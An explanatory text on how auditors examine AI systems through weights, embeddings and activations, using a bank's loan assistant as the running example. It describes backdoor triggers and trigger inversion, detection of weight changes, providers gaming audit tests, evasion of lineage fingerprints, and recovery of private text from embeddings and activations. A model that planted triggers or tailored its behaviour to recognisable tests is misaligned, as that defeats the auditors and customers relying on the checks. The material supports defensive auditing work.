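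### How much access an audit needs

The practical argument over access is about the purpose of an audit more than about cryptography. Casper and colleagues list five weaknesses of black-box audits. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms for a living, replied to all five in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), on her blog mathbabe.

The first problem on the list is coverage. A system accepts so many possible inputs that auditors have to guess which ones matter, and Casper and colleagues cite evidence that auditors miss jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and backdoors. O'Neil answers that she uses all the historical data she can get instead of guessing. These data show how the system treated actual people, so they are better evidence of past harm than invented test cases. But getting them requires more than black-box access as Casper and colleagues define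 it, because the company has to hand over its records. The records also can't contain an attack that nobody has tried yet.

Casper and colleagues also object that a black-box auditor can't study the parts of a system separately, for example the model without its output filter. O'Neil agrees, but says that an auditor's job is to decide whether something is going wrong, not where. That is reasonable for the bank's customers, who use only the whole system, but not for checking a claim about the model alone. If the provider says that its model refuses to help with fraud, but the refusals actually come from a filter, another company that uses the model without the filter will get a different product from the one the auditor tested.

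The two sides disagree less about misleading results than they seem to. Casper and colleagues warn that a system can pass a simple discrimination test even though its reasoning is biased, and that a developer who knows the tests can tailor the system's answers to them. O'Neil says she doesn't care about the reasoning as long as the system consistently passes a battery of tests. She has a good case if the battery covers the decisions that real applicants received. But if it consists of queries that the provider can recognise, Godinot's proof applies, and passing consistently shows very little.

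The fourth complaint is that explanations produced from inputs and outputs alone are often unreliable. O'Neil goes further and calls explanations of algorithms "almost always nonsense", so she prefers to test for harm. But Casper and colleagues note that people in the European Union may have a legal right to an explanation when an automated decision harms them. Equal approval rates across groups would not explain why a particular applicant was rejected.

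Finally, Casper and colleagues say that black-box audits offer little help in fixing a failure. O'Neil agrees, but argues that an auditor who is also paid to fix problems has a reason to find fixable ones. That is a sound argument against auditors selling repairs, but an independent auditor could still use white-box access to check whether a repair removed the fault or only its symptoms on the test set.

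O'Neil's approach suits questions about what a system has done to people. To find out whether the bank refused more qualified applicants from one group last year, a regulator needs the decisions, the applicants' circumstances and their group membership, and would learn little more from activations. Casper and colleagues are more convincing about what a system could do in conditions that haven't arisen yet. With the weights, an auditor can search for harmful inputs much more efficiently, or fine-tune the model to see whether it still has a dangerous ability that it no longer shows.

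Inspecting a model's internals can sometimes reveal latent harmful capabilities, but the white-box theorems show that even access to the full weights does not guarantee finding what a provider has hidden. Some advocates of deeper access therefore promise too much. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, for example, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) compare black-box testing to biology without a microscope and say that inspection can reveal such capabilities independently of how a company deploys the model.

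## Evidence from weights

Full access to the weights lets an auditor answer several narrow questions, but it can't rule out a hidden backdoor. Suppose the bank stops renting its model and downloads one with public weights, pays a contractor to fine-tune it on old loan files, and runs the result on its own machines. The auditor can now read every weight. They want to know whether the model in service is the one the bank tested, whether it comes from the model the contractor named, and what the fine-tuning changed. They also want to know whether the model could reproduce customers' letters and whether anyone planted a trigger.

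### Whether two files hold the same model

The bank stores the weights in a file, so the auditor can check them with a cryptographic hash, like any software download. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit string. Changing one bit of the file produces a very different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same string. If the file on the server in June has the same hash that the bank recorded for the model it tested in March, the two files are identical, which no test of the model's answers could establish.

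A match doesn't show who made the model. Model signing is meant to establish that. A match also doesn't show that the server uses this file to answer requests, since a dishonest operator could keep the tested file on disk and run another.

A mismatch proves less than a match, because harmless changes also alter the hash. Operators often quantise a model, which means storing each weight in fewer bits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Using 4 bits instead of 16, for example, leaves only 16 possible levels for each weight. If the levels lie 0.01 apart, a weight of 0.0337 becomes 0.03. This rounding slightly changes nearly every weight, which is enough to produce a completely different hash.

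The auditor then has to measure how similar the weights are. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) samples weights from the same positions in two models and computes their cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. A 4-bit copy of the open model Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against its original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool needed to read only 149 MB of the 4.4 GB file.

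Other fingerprints separate copies of a model from different models by a smaller margin. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compares which words two models' late layers favour on 250 fixed prompts. A model's similarity to its compressed copy was 0.92 at 8 bits but only 0.82 to 0.85 at 4 bits, while the most similar pair of different models reached 0.81.

Rounding a model's weights even slightly can change the decision on a borderline loan application, so the bank should repeat its tests on the compressed copy and record that copy's hash.

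### Whether one model descends from another

Fine-tuning also changes the hash, so the hash can't confirm which model the contractor started from. Public records are of limited help because developers fill in a model's parentage themselves on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Bin Adil and Aamir cite a count in which more than 60% of models there had no parent listed.

In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) test whether two models share a lineage. The null hypothesis is that the developers trained the two models from separate random starting weights. The test relies on the fact that shuffling the units in a feed-forward layer, together with their connections, leaves the model's output unchanged. Random starting weights favour no particular order, and the usual training methods treat all units alike. If two models are independent, unit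 5 of one is therefore no more likely to resemble unit 5 of the other than any other unit in that layer. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but keeps them in the same order.

The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, choosing the pairs that give the best overall match, and checks whether paired units have the same positions. If a layer had only ten units, all ten would be in matching positions by chance about once in 3.6 million tries (10!). Zhu and colleagues convert the agreement in each layer into a p-value, the probability of at least that much agreement between independent models, and combine the p-values across layers.

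Zhu and colleagues compared 21 models with the architecture of Meta's Llama 7B and correctly identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs. One of these models was Llemma, whose developers had trained Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens. The test also confirmed that Miqu, a leaked Mistral model, is related to Llama 2 70B. When Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same data from different random starting weights, the test correctly did not identify them as related.

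A copier can defeat this test by shuffling the units after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues devised another version, which compares two parts of each layer that any such shuffle must reorder together. It doesn't give exact p-values, but its results on 141 pairs of unrelated models were distributed as p-values should be. It also detected the relation after they retrained individual layers from scratch.

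Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, test whether two models are related and can usually get a p-value from the embedding tables alone. In a 2026 version of the paper, they report no errors on a benchmark of known lineages. When they added random noise to the embeddings, the models became useless before the test stopped detecting the relation. They acknowledge that deliberately rearranging the weights in some ways might still hide it.

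Simpler fingerprints make more mistakes. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) reports 90% detection and 4.44% false positives on 120 pairs, which means the method detected 27 of 30 related pairs and wrongly matched 4 of 90 unrelated ones. At that rate, an auditor who compared the contractor's model with 37 possible parents would expect one or two false matches. Bin Adil and Aamir, who consider a false accusation worse than a missed copy, found the right parent in 13 of 13 cases, with no false matches among 107 unrelated pairs. By the 3/n rule, the false-match rate could still be nearly 3%.

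It is less certain how much later training a fingerprint can survive. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) found traces of the random starting weights after training on about 10 billion tokens. However, *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) warns that extensive further training, or pruning parts of the network, can weaken weight-based fingerprints.

A positive result shows that two models share an origin, but not which came first, whether both descend from a third, or whether the developer had permission. A negative result doesn't rule out distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's answers. The new model has its own starting weights, so Zhu and colleagues count it as independent.

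In July 2025 a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B instead of training it from scratch. In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) had calculated how widely the weights vary in each of the four attention matrices of every layer. This gave them four curves per model, running from the first layer to the last, and they compared the shapes of these curves across twelve models. The curves for Pangu and Qwen had an average correlation of 0.927, while most pairs of models fell between 0.3 and 0.7. Models publicly documented as derived from another model also had curves very similar to those of the original.

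Huawei's research lab denied the accusation the next day, saying that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). The accusers had also found a Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's code (zhangxinyue, TMTPost, 2025). Huawei replied that it had referenced other open-source code in line with the relevant standards, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. The notice is evidence that Huawei reused code, which is common and often permitted, but not that it reused weights.

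The correlation is suspicious but doesn't settle the matter. A curve with a few dozen points contains far less information than a match between thousands of units, and correlations within Alibaba's own Qwen family ran as high as 0.9. Zhang and Goldstein report a 99.2% detection rate for the method at 1% false positives on their benchmark, but they still class Pangu as a model of unclear origin. HonestAGI's analysis was later taken offline, and Bin Adil and Aamir complain that no neutral party could rerun the numbers during the dispute. Huawei's training logs and saved weights from early in training would be more direct evidence, but outsiders can't access them.

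### What fine-tuning changed

If the bank has kept the original model, the auditor can subtract its weights from the contractor's version. For a weight matrix W and its later version W′, the change is ΔW = W′ − W. This matrix may have millions of entries, so the auditor needs a way to summarise it. Singular value decomposition writes it as a sum of simple parts, with the largest first:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

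Each part measures how much of one pattern, v, the incoming activation contains, and adds a proportional amount of another pattern, u, to the layer's output. The singular value σ sets the strength of the effect. If the singular values are 9, 2 and 1, the first part accounts for 81/86, or 94%, of the total squared change. When fine-tuning has mainly taught a model one new habit, the first few parts may therefore account for most of the change.

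Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use these directions to monitor a model while it runs. They take the 20 leading output directions from each of two matrices in every layer. For each direction, they record the highest and lowest cosine similarity with the activations in ordinary conversations, then flag any conversation that falls outside that range. They tested this on models that drop their safety rules when a trigger appears, and on models that developers had trained to forget or block certain content. The detection rates below are for conversations that contained the trigger or that content.

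| What someone had done to the model | Detected | False positives on ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|
| Planted a trigger through a small set of added weights (five types) | 100% for four types, 66.67% for the other | 0.20–0.42% |
| Planted a trigger by fine-tuning all the weights (three types) | 93.33–100% | 0.56–0.60% |
| Planted a trigger through falsified human ratings | 99.81% | 0.70% |
| Trained it to forget Harry Potter | 91.00% | 1.79% |
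| Trained it to forget hazardous biology and hacking | 36.21% | 0.74% |
| Trained it to block harmful content | 95.42% | 0.90% |

Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the 66.67% result to trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", that also occurred in the ordinary chats. They got a much better result with other trigger words.

The false-positive rate falls as traffic accumulates. The nth ordinary conversation sets a new high along a given direction with probability 1/n, and a new low with the same probability. With t directions, the rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 32 × 40 = 1,280 directions, so this limit falls to 1% after 256,000 conversations. However, each flagged conversation widens the range, and a second use of the same trigger may then go unnoticed, so someone at the bank has to investigate the first alarm.

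This kind of monitoring detects a trigger only once somebody uses it. To find out before deployment what fine-tuning had changed, Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million chat transcripts through three open models and looked at the most extreme transcripts along each direction. Qwen had 26 directions linked to emoji, while the other two models had one or two. When given 50 prompts that suited an emoji, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The method would miss a trigger that appears in none of the transcripts. It can also miss a subject that was present in training. Political material made up 1.74% to 3.74% of OLMo's fine-tuning data, but none of OLMo's directions was labelled political.

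In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a model to describe in words how fine-tuning had changed it. They made 4,760 fine-tuned versions of the model, each of which brings up a hidden topic, such as basketball, only when a message starts with a particular three-digit code. They used 4,660 of these to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be attached to any of the versions. With the adapter attached, each version should correctly answer the question "What topic were you trained on?"

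They tested the adapter on the remaining 100 versions, and another language model rated how similar the answers were to the true topic on a scale of 1 to 5. On the small open model Qwen3-4B, the average was 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 without it. The adapter also worked when an invisible character replaced the code as the trigger, although its training included no triggers of that kind.

Goel and colleagues trained another adapter to name the secret code itself, but it got none of the 100 test cases right on any of five models. They suggest that working backwards to a trigger may be inherently harder than finding the behaviour it sets off. Similarly, a website can check a password against a stored hash without being able to work out the password from it. The adapters also didn't transfer to other kinds of change. On models fine-tuned on news stories, the topic adapter scored 1.25, while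 an adapter trained for that task scored 4.22.

Since every test model had a hidden topic, these scores don't show how often the adapter would falsely report one for a harmless model. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes later work that used another round of training to reduce invented self-reports. It is also unclear how such adapters work. *Introspection Adapters* (2026), which trains models to report behaviours they have learned, leaves open whether this is strictly introspection. If the adapter's output indicated that the bank's model had learned to favour a certain employer, the bank's auditor should treat this as a lead and test it on matched loan applications.

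### What the model has memorised

The contractor trained on real loan files, so the auditor may want to know whether the model could reproduce a customer's letter. The probability that a language model continues a given opening with an exact passage is the product of the passage's token probabilities:

P(passage | opening) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each p is the probability of the correct next token, given the opening and all the correct tokens before it. If a passage has 50 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.99, the product is about 0.61, so the model would reproduce the passage in about three out of five attempts. At 0.9 per token, the product is only 0.005, or about one attempt in 200. The auditor can calculate these rates without making any attempts, because running the known text through the model once gives all 50 probabilities.

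Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, applied this to 200 books and 14 models. They took 50 tokens of a book as the opening and the next 50 as the passage, then moved ten characters forward and repeated the process until the end. They counted a passage as extractable if its probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token.

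Most of the models had memorised little of most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and the first Harry Potter book. Passages that the model had at least a 1% probability of reproducing covered 91% of the Harry Potter book, and those with at least a 50% probability covered 43%. Given only the first few words of the first chapter, the model could produce a near-perfect copy of the whole book. The same model had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from a large collection of pirated books in Llama's training data, so a model with a low average can still have memorised a particular book completely.

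Cooper and colleagues also tested text the models could not have memorised. From a novel published after Llama 3.1's training, they could extract only the copyright notice and some popular quotations. Phi 4's developers had not trained it on whole copyrighted books, and the only passages the researchers could extract from one such book were famous quotations, such as those from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. A high probability is therefore strong evidence that a passage was in the training data, but the model may have learned it from a source other than the book being tested.

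The results support neither side's general description of language models in copyright disputes. Authors often call the models copying machines, while AI companies say they contain only statistical correlations. Cooper and colleagues argue that if a model contains most of a book, the model could count as an infringing copy, and a court could order its destruction. They don't address whether training is fair use, the exception in US law that allows some copying without permission. A copy inside the model might also be fair use, but they expect the analysis to differ somewhat, especially if the company publishes the weights. The differences between books also make it harder for a few authors to sue on behalf of all. Richard Kadrey was one of the authors who sued Meta, but passages with a probability of at least 1% covered less than 0.4% of his novel *Sandman Slim* in Llama 3.1 70B. The court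 decided that case in Meta's favour.

At the bank, the auditor could run the same calculation on customers' letters and on similar letters that the contractor never received. The second set is needed because stock phrases such as "I am writing to request" are easy to predict without memorisation. A low score would not prove that a letter was absent from the training data, since Llama had trained on many books that it barely memorised. The auditor should check account numbers separately, because a model can memorise one without memorising the rest of the letter.

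### Whether someone planted a trigger

TrojAI, a programme funded by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, started in 2020 and aimed to find hidden triggers in finished models without access to their training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. Its teams developed two main approaches, weight analysis and trigger inversion.

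In weight analysis, an auditor searches a model's weights for statistical anomalies without running the model. The method is quick and works best on small models when the auditor has a reference set to compare against. In large models, the anomalies left by a trigger are too small to distinguish from ordinary variation in the weights.

Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. For the loan assistant, a program could start with a random string, add it to many unsuitable applications, and keep changing it to make approval more likely. Access to the weights lets the program calculate which changes are most promising. A short string that gets every application approved would be a serious finding. This approach takes much more computing but was arguably the most successful in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew.

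The search is much harder in a large language model, because there are so many possible inputs and the auditor may not know which behaviour to look for. The trigger may also be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation instead of a fixed string. Reese and colleagues conclude that traditional detection methods are obsolete and computationally infeasible for these models. Some newer scanners look for suspiciously confident outputs, so the auditor doesn't need to know the target behaviour, but Goel and colleagues caution that such outputs are not always a reliable sign.

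A detector that scores well on one set of models may not score well on another. The TrojAI teams had to do substantial new work whenever they moved from images to text or another field. NIST, the US standards agency that ran the public leaderboard, warns that a score reflects a detector's performance only on the dataset tested.

A scanner can also find a trigger that nobody planted. Models learn accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can sometimes exploit these like a deliberate backdoor. If the auditor finds a string that gets every loan approved, the bank has a serious security problem, but the string alone doesn't prove that the contractor put it there.

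Removing a trigger without damaging the rest of the model is still an unsolved problem. Reese and colleagues found that existing methods reduce the risk but don't guarantee that the model is clean. The bank would usually be safer going back to the original download, checking its hash, and having someone else repeat the fine-tuning with data the bank has inspected.

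## Evidence from embeddings

An auditor needs the passage embeddings in the bank's document database to identify which document the bank's assistant consulted before it answered a particular question. The model's weights, which include its token embeddings, don't contain this information. Passage embeddings are lists of numbers, or vectors, that can preserve traces of policies, letters and customers' messages even after the bank has deleted the texts.

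### Which document the system retrieved

Most vector databases find documents by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

Here a·b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| is the length of a. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, but this example uses two. Suppose a customer's question about an overdraft fee has the vector (3, 4), the current fee policy has (4, 3), and the 2023 policy, which should have been deleted, has (5, 12).

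- Current policy: (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 24/25 = 0.960
- 2023 policy: (3×5 + 4×12) / (5×13) = 63/65 = 0.969

Suppose a bank's system retrieves an outdated 2023 policy, and its assistant promises a refund that the bank no longer gives. An auditor who sees only the question and the answer may conclude that the model invented the refund. The retrieval record would show that the model followed the document it received, and that the bank needs to clean up its database. The bank should therefore log the search text, the exact wording and scores of the retrieved passages, and the version of the embedding model, along with the rest of the prompt context.

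The auditor often can't reconstruct this later, because the bank keeps adding and removing documents. Somebody may also have tampered with the search. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) describes an attack on the embedding model that makes records containing a trigger word displace relevant ones from the search results. If the attacker then deletes those records, the log may be the only remaining evidence.

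The version matters because vectors from different models are not interchangeable, even after conversion. *Cross-Version Compatibility of TESSERA Embeddings Through Lightweight Translation* (2026) converted vectors from one version of a satellite-image model to the next. The converted vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.962 to the correct ones, but the nearest match was the right one only 28% of the time. In the bank's example, a difference of less than 0.01 determined which policy the customer got.

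### Recovering text from stored vectors

Text can often be recovered from its embedding, although companies sometimes store embeddings instead of text because they believe this is impossible. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*. They trained one language model to guess a text from its embedding, and another to correct the guess. The program embeds the first guess, and the correcting model uses the guess, its embedding, the target embedding and the difference between the two embeddings to write a better version. The program repeats this up to 50 times, each time keeping the few candidates whose embeddings are closest to the target.

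For Wikipedia passages of 32 tokens, or roughly two dozen words, the first guess was never exactly right, but the full procedure recovered 92% of the passages word for word. With an OpenAI embedding model, the success rate fell from 61% for passages of about 32 tokens to 8% for passages averaging 81 tokens. On short extracts from clinical notes, into which other researchers had inserted fictitious names, the method recovered 89% of the full names but only 26% of the extracts exactly. One reconstruction changed the patient's name from "Arntson" to "Arpson", so an auditor who relied on it would have looked for the wrong person.

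In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis, Langerak and colleagues (2025) reproduced the main results and confirmed that accuracy falls as texts get longer. They also recovered some passwords, even though passwords have little meaning for an embedding to capture.

Newer commercial models remain vulnerable, at least for short texts. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tested the method on English texts of 60 to 80 characters, with at most five rounds of correction. From OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, they recovered 47.4% of health-related prompts and 24.5% of general ones, ignoring capitalization. The figures for Mistral's model were 31.6% and 18.5%. Many health prompts follow a pattern such as "What are the symptoms of...", which a language model could partly guess without any embedding. Elaasar and Lopes did not measure how often that happens.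 They also did not check how well the method recovers names and numbers, which would matter most in a bank's files.

The inversion method needs a separately trained pair of models for each embedding model. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) presents a version without that requirement, which recovers the key meaning of a text. *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* (2026) extends inversion to databases of page images, which a bank might use to store payslips.

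All these attackers need access to the embedding model, but a thief who has copied a database may not know which model produced it. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translate an unknown model's vectors into those of a known model without any text embedded by both. This can work because different models tend to arrange meanings in similar ways, with "refund" near "fee" and far from "giraffe". They train the translator so that its output is hard to distinguish from the known model's real vectors, translating a vector there and back returns the original, and vectors that were close together stay close.

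On text like the translator's training data, the true counterpart was the nearest of 8,192 candidates to the translated vector in 82% to 100% of cases, depending on the pair of models. On patient records, the range was 1% to 100%. Jha and colleagues then inverted the translated vectors of 50 emails from the energy company Enron. For the best pair of models, a language model judged that 80% of the resulting texts revealed something about the original email. The texts were still rough, and an email listing trades came back as "future transactions may await John G".

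Training was unstable, and Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts. It also took a lot of data. The translator worked almost as well with 50,000 stolen vectors as with a million, but with 10,000 it found the right counterpart only 1% of the time. A bank with a few thousand stored passages is therefore fairly safe from this method. The geometry may also be less universal than the title of Jha and colleagues' paper suggests. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared four language models and found that, on one measure, architecture type predicted their similarity better than developer or training data did.

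### Recovering prompts from activations

A passage embedding compresses a whole text into one vector. A language model's activations, also called hidden states, contain much more because the model computes a vector at every token position in every layer. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that two different prompts to a standard language model almost never produce the same activation at the last position.

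The proof treats the difference between the two prompts' activations as a function of the weights. This function is so smooth that it must be zero either for all weights or only on an infinitely thin set of them, like a line drawn on a dartboard. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights for which the function isn't zero. Random starting weights therefore have probability zero of being in the thin set, and ordinary training doesn't move them into it. Nikolaou and colleagues also made about five billion comparisons between prompts and found no two with the same activation.

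A program can also recover the prompt from the activations. The first activation depends only on the first token, so the program tries tokens from the vocabulary until one reproduces it. With that token fixed, it does the same for the second position, and so on. On the small model GPT-2, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without error, taking 28 seconds each on average. It also made no errors on ten-token prompts with 4-bit copies of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The program needs the model's weights and one layer's activations at every position. Nobody has an efficient method that works from the last activation alone.

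The theorem assumes that numbers are stored with unlimited precision. In practice, an activation of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each can take at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ values. With a vocabulary of 2¹⁷ tokens, there are 2⁶⁸⁰⁰⁰ prompts of 4,000 tokens, so some of them must have the same last activation. An auditor is very unlikely to meet such a pair by chance. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) found no such pairs at full precision or when activations were rounded to 8 bits, and a few at 4 bits. The activations for the hardest-to-distinguish prompts also moved closer together as the prompts got longer.

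Failed recoveries are easy to recognise. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used a slower search on GPT-2 and recovered 97.5% of 200 ten-token prompts. When they ran the recovered texts through the model again, correct texts reproduced the original activations almost perfectly, while a wrong token made the total error about ten billion times larger. An auditor could therefore discard failed recoveries without seeing the original text.

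The key-value cache and the model's output probabilities also carry this risk. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) cites work in which a provider recovers a user's prompt from one layer of the cache. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the theorem to output probabilities.

### Stored vectors as evidence and as personal data

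Suppose a customer asked the bank to delete a letter, and the bank says it has done so. The auditor can check the vector database without inversion by embedding the customer's own copy with the bank's embedding model and searching for a matching vector. Morris and colleagues treat a cosine similarity of exactly 1 as confirmation of the original text, since two texts rarely share an embedding. The auditor has to use the same version of the model and split the letter into passages as the bank did, and should allow for small rounding differences. If the search finds nothing, a mistake in any of these steps could be the reason.

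A match shows that the database contains the letter's vector, but not when somebody put it there or whether the assistant ever used it. To find that out, the auditor needs dated records and the retrieval log. If nobody has a copy of the letter, the auditor can try to reconstruct the text from a stored vector, which is called inversion, and then embed the result to check it against that vector.

The same property makes the vectors sensitive. Morris and colleagues conclude that embeddings need the same precautions as the text they came from. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that anyone who stores activations is effectively storing the user's exact words, and should have the same data-protection obligations. They contrast this with a 2024 opinion by Hamburg's data protection commissioner that a language model's weights are not personal data. That opinion concerned training data, not what a model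 computes from a customer's message.

If they are right, deleting a customer's letter means deleting its vectors and any saved activations too. Auditors who copied the database would also be handling customer data, so they should search it on the bank's own systems where possible.

The bank can make inversion harder. Seputis and colleagues found that adding random noise to the vectors or rounding each entry to 8 bits reduces the risk, and that search still works well after rounding. Multiplying every vector by a secret number doesn't help, as *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) points out. If the bank turns (3, 4) into (21, 28), an attacker can divide by the length and recover the original direction. Noise makes audits harder, because the customer's letter would no longer match its stored vector exactly. Rounding is less of a problem, since the auditor can round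 their own vector in the same way.

### Whether embeddings reveal bias

Embeddings also reflect associations in the text that a model learned from. The standard way to measure these is the word embedding association test (WEAT), which Caliskan and colleagues adapted in 2017 from a psychological test of human bias. *Local Contrastive Editing of Gender Stereotypes* (2024) sets out the formula. It compares two sets of target words, X and Y, with two sets of attribute words, A and B. At the bank, X and Y could be English and Polish surnames, A could contain words such as "reliable", and B words such as "default". Each surname w gets a score:

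s(w) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B

The effect size compares the two groups of surnames:

d = (average s over X − average s over Y) / standard deviation of s over all the surnames

Suppose two English surnames score 0.10 and 0.06, and two Polish ones 0.02 and −0.02. The averages are 0.08 and 0, the standard deviation is about 0.045, and the effect size d is about 1.8, close to the maximum of 2. A permutation test measures how often a random regrouping of the names gives a difference at least as large. There are only six ways to divide four names into a first and a second pair, and one of them is the actual grouping, so the p-value is 1/6, or 17%. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) warns that a large effect size need not be statistically significant.

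The effect size is also a poor measure of how strong the association is. If all four scores were ten times smaller, d would still be 1.8. *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (2021) proves that the effect size can be zero even when individual words are biased, so a low score doesn't rule out bias. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a proof that the test systematically overestimates bias.

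An auditor needs to know, more importantly, whether the score predicts how an application treats people. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) trained hundreds of models to detect hate speech or to work out whom a pronoun refers to. They raised and lowered the bias in the underlying word embeddings, then measured whether the application's performance gap between groups changed with it. The correlation was moderately high in a handful of conditions, but absent or negative in most.

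Their work in Spanish found two problems with the existing test's word lists. The test was a literal translation, with names such as Amy, which are rare in Spanish-speaking countries and sound upper-class there. Its words for both science and art were almost all grammatically feminine, which by itself pulls them closer to words for women. Polish also has grammatical gender, so an auditor at the bank couldn't simply translate an English list.

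Those experiments used older word embeddings, and later results are mixed. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) reviews studies that found weak links in fine-tuned models and others that found stronger links when models worked from prompts or wrote summaries. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) attributes part of the disagreement to researchers using different measures for the model and the application.

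A recent experiment on eight current language models supports the sceptics, though it used prompts rather than vectors to measure associations. In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) asked the models to estimate a person's educational background from a Chilean surname alone. Seven of the eight gave surnames linked to the elite a significantly higher chance of high status than common surnames, by up to 62 percentage points. The models then scored applications for jobs, fellowships, university places and legal aid that were identical except for the name. An elite surname had a negligible effect in five models and no consistent advantage in the other three. The correlation between association and treatment was 0.20 (p = 0.63). Eight models are too few to rule out a link, but some clearly showed a strong association with no visible effect on decisions.

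A WEAT score therefore doesn't prove that the loan assistant discriminates. It is a reason to submit matched applications that differ only in the surname, and the results of that test belong in the finding. The same test is needed if the bank cites a low score in its defence. Embeddings affect the outcome more directly if a system ranks people by similarity, for instance by matching CVs to a job advert, but even then the auditor can compare the rankings themselves.

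### Whether the inputs have changed

A clean test run puts an upper limit on the leak rate, but that limit no longer holds once customers start sending different kinds of requests. To detect such a change, the auditor can embed a sample of last month's messages and a sample of this month's, then run a two-sample test on the embeddings. The null hypothesis is that both samples come from the same distribution.

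A common choice is maximum mean discrepancy, which *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) uses to find changes in malicious software. In its simplest form, it compares average similarities within and between the months:

MMD² = average within June + average within July − 2 × average between June and July

If the average similarity is 0.60 within the first group of messages, 0.62 within the second and 0.55 between the two, the result is 0.60 + 0.62 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.12. To judge whether that is large, the auditor pools all the messages, divides them at random into two groups and recalculates the result, repeating this many times. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) sets its threshold with 1,000 such shuffles. If only a few shuffles reach 0.12, chance is a poor explanation for the difference.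 With plain cosine similarity, the test detects only a shift in the average direction of the vectors, so researchers often use other similarity functions that also detect changes in their spread.

*How fine a change can moments see?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which two-sample tests on compressed representations were the strongest family of methods. These tests still depend on what the embedding captures. If an embedding model places Polish and English versions of a question close together, the test may miss a rise in Polish messages, even if the assistant handles those messages worse. Small changes are also hard to detect. In image experiments, *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) found that inputs an attacker had subtly altered were the hardest to detect when they made up a small share of the total.

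A significant result means that the messages have probably changed, but it does not show why they changed or whether the answers have got worse. Customers may just be asking about a new savings account. With very large samples, even trivial differences become significant. A bank that tests every month at the 5% level also has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm a year. If the bank switched embedding models between the two samples, the test will detect a change even if customers are writing exactly the same messages as before. *A Representation Learning Approach to Feature Drift Detection in Wireless Networks* (2025) adds a separate step to assess whether a detected change matters. The auditor could do this at the bank by drawing new test messages from this month's traffic and checking the system's answers to them.

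The test can also miss the most harmful changes. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) distinguishes a change in the inputs from a change in the correct response to them, and from a change confined to one subgroup. If the bank abolishes refunds on 1 July and customers keep asking for them in the same words, the June and July embeddings will look alike, but every answer based on the old policy will be wrong.

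## Reading activations with probes and sparse autoencoders

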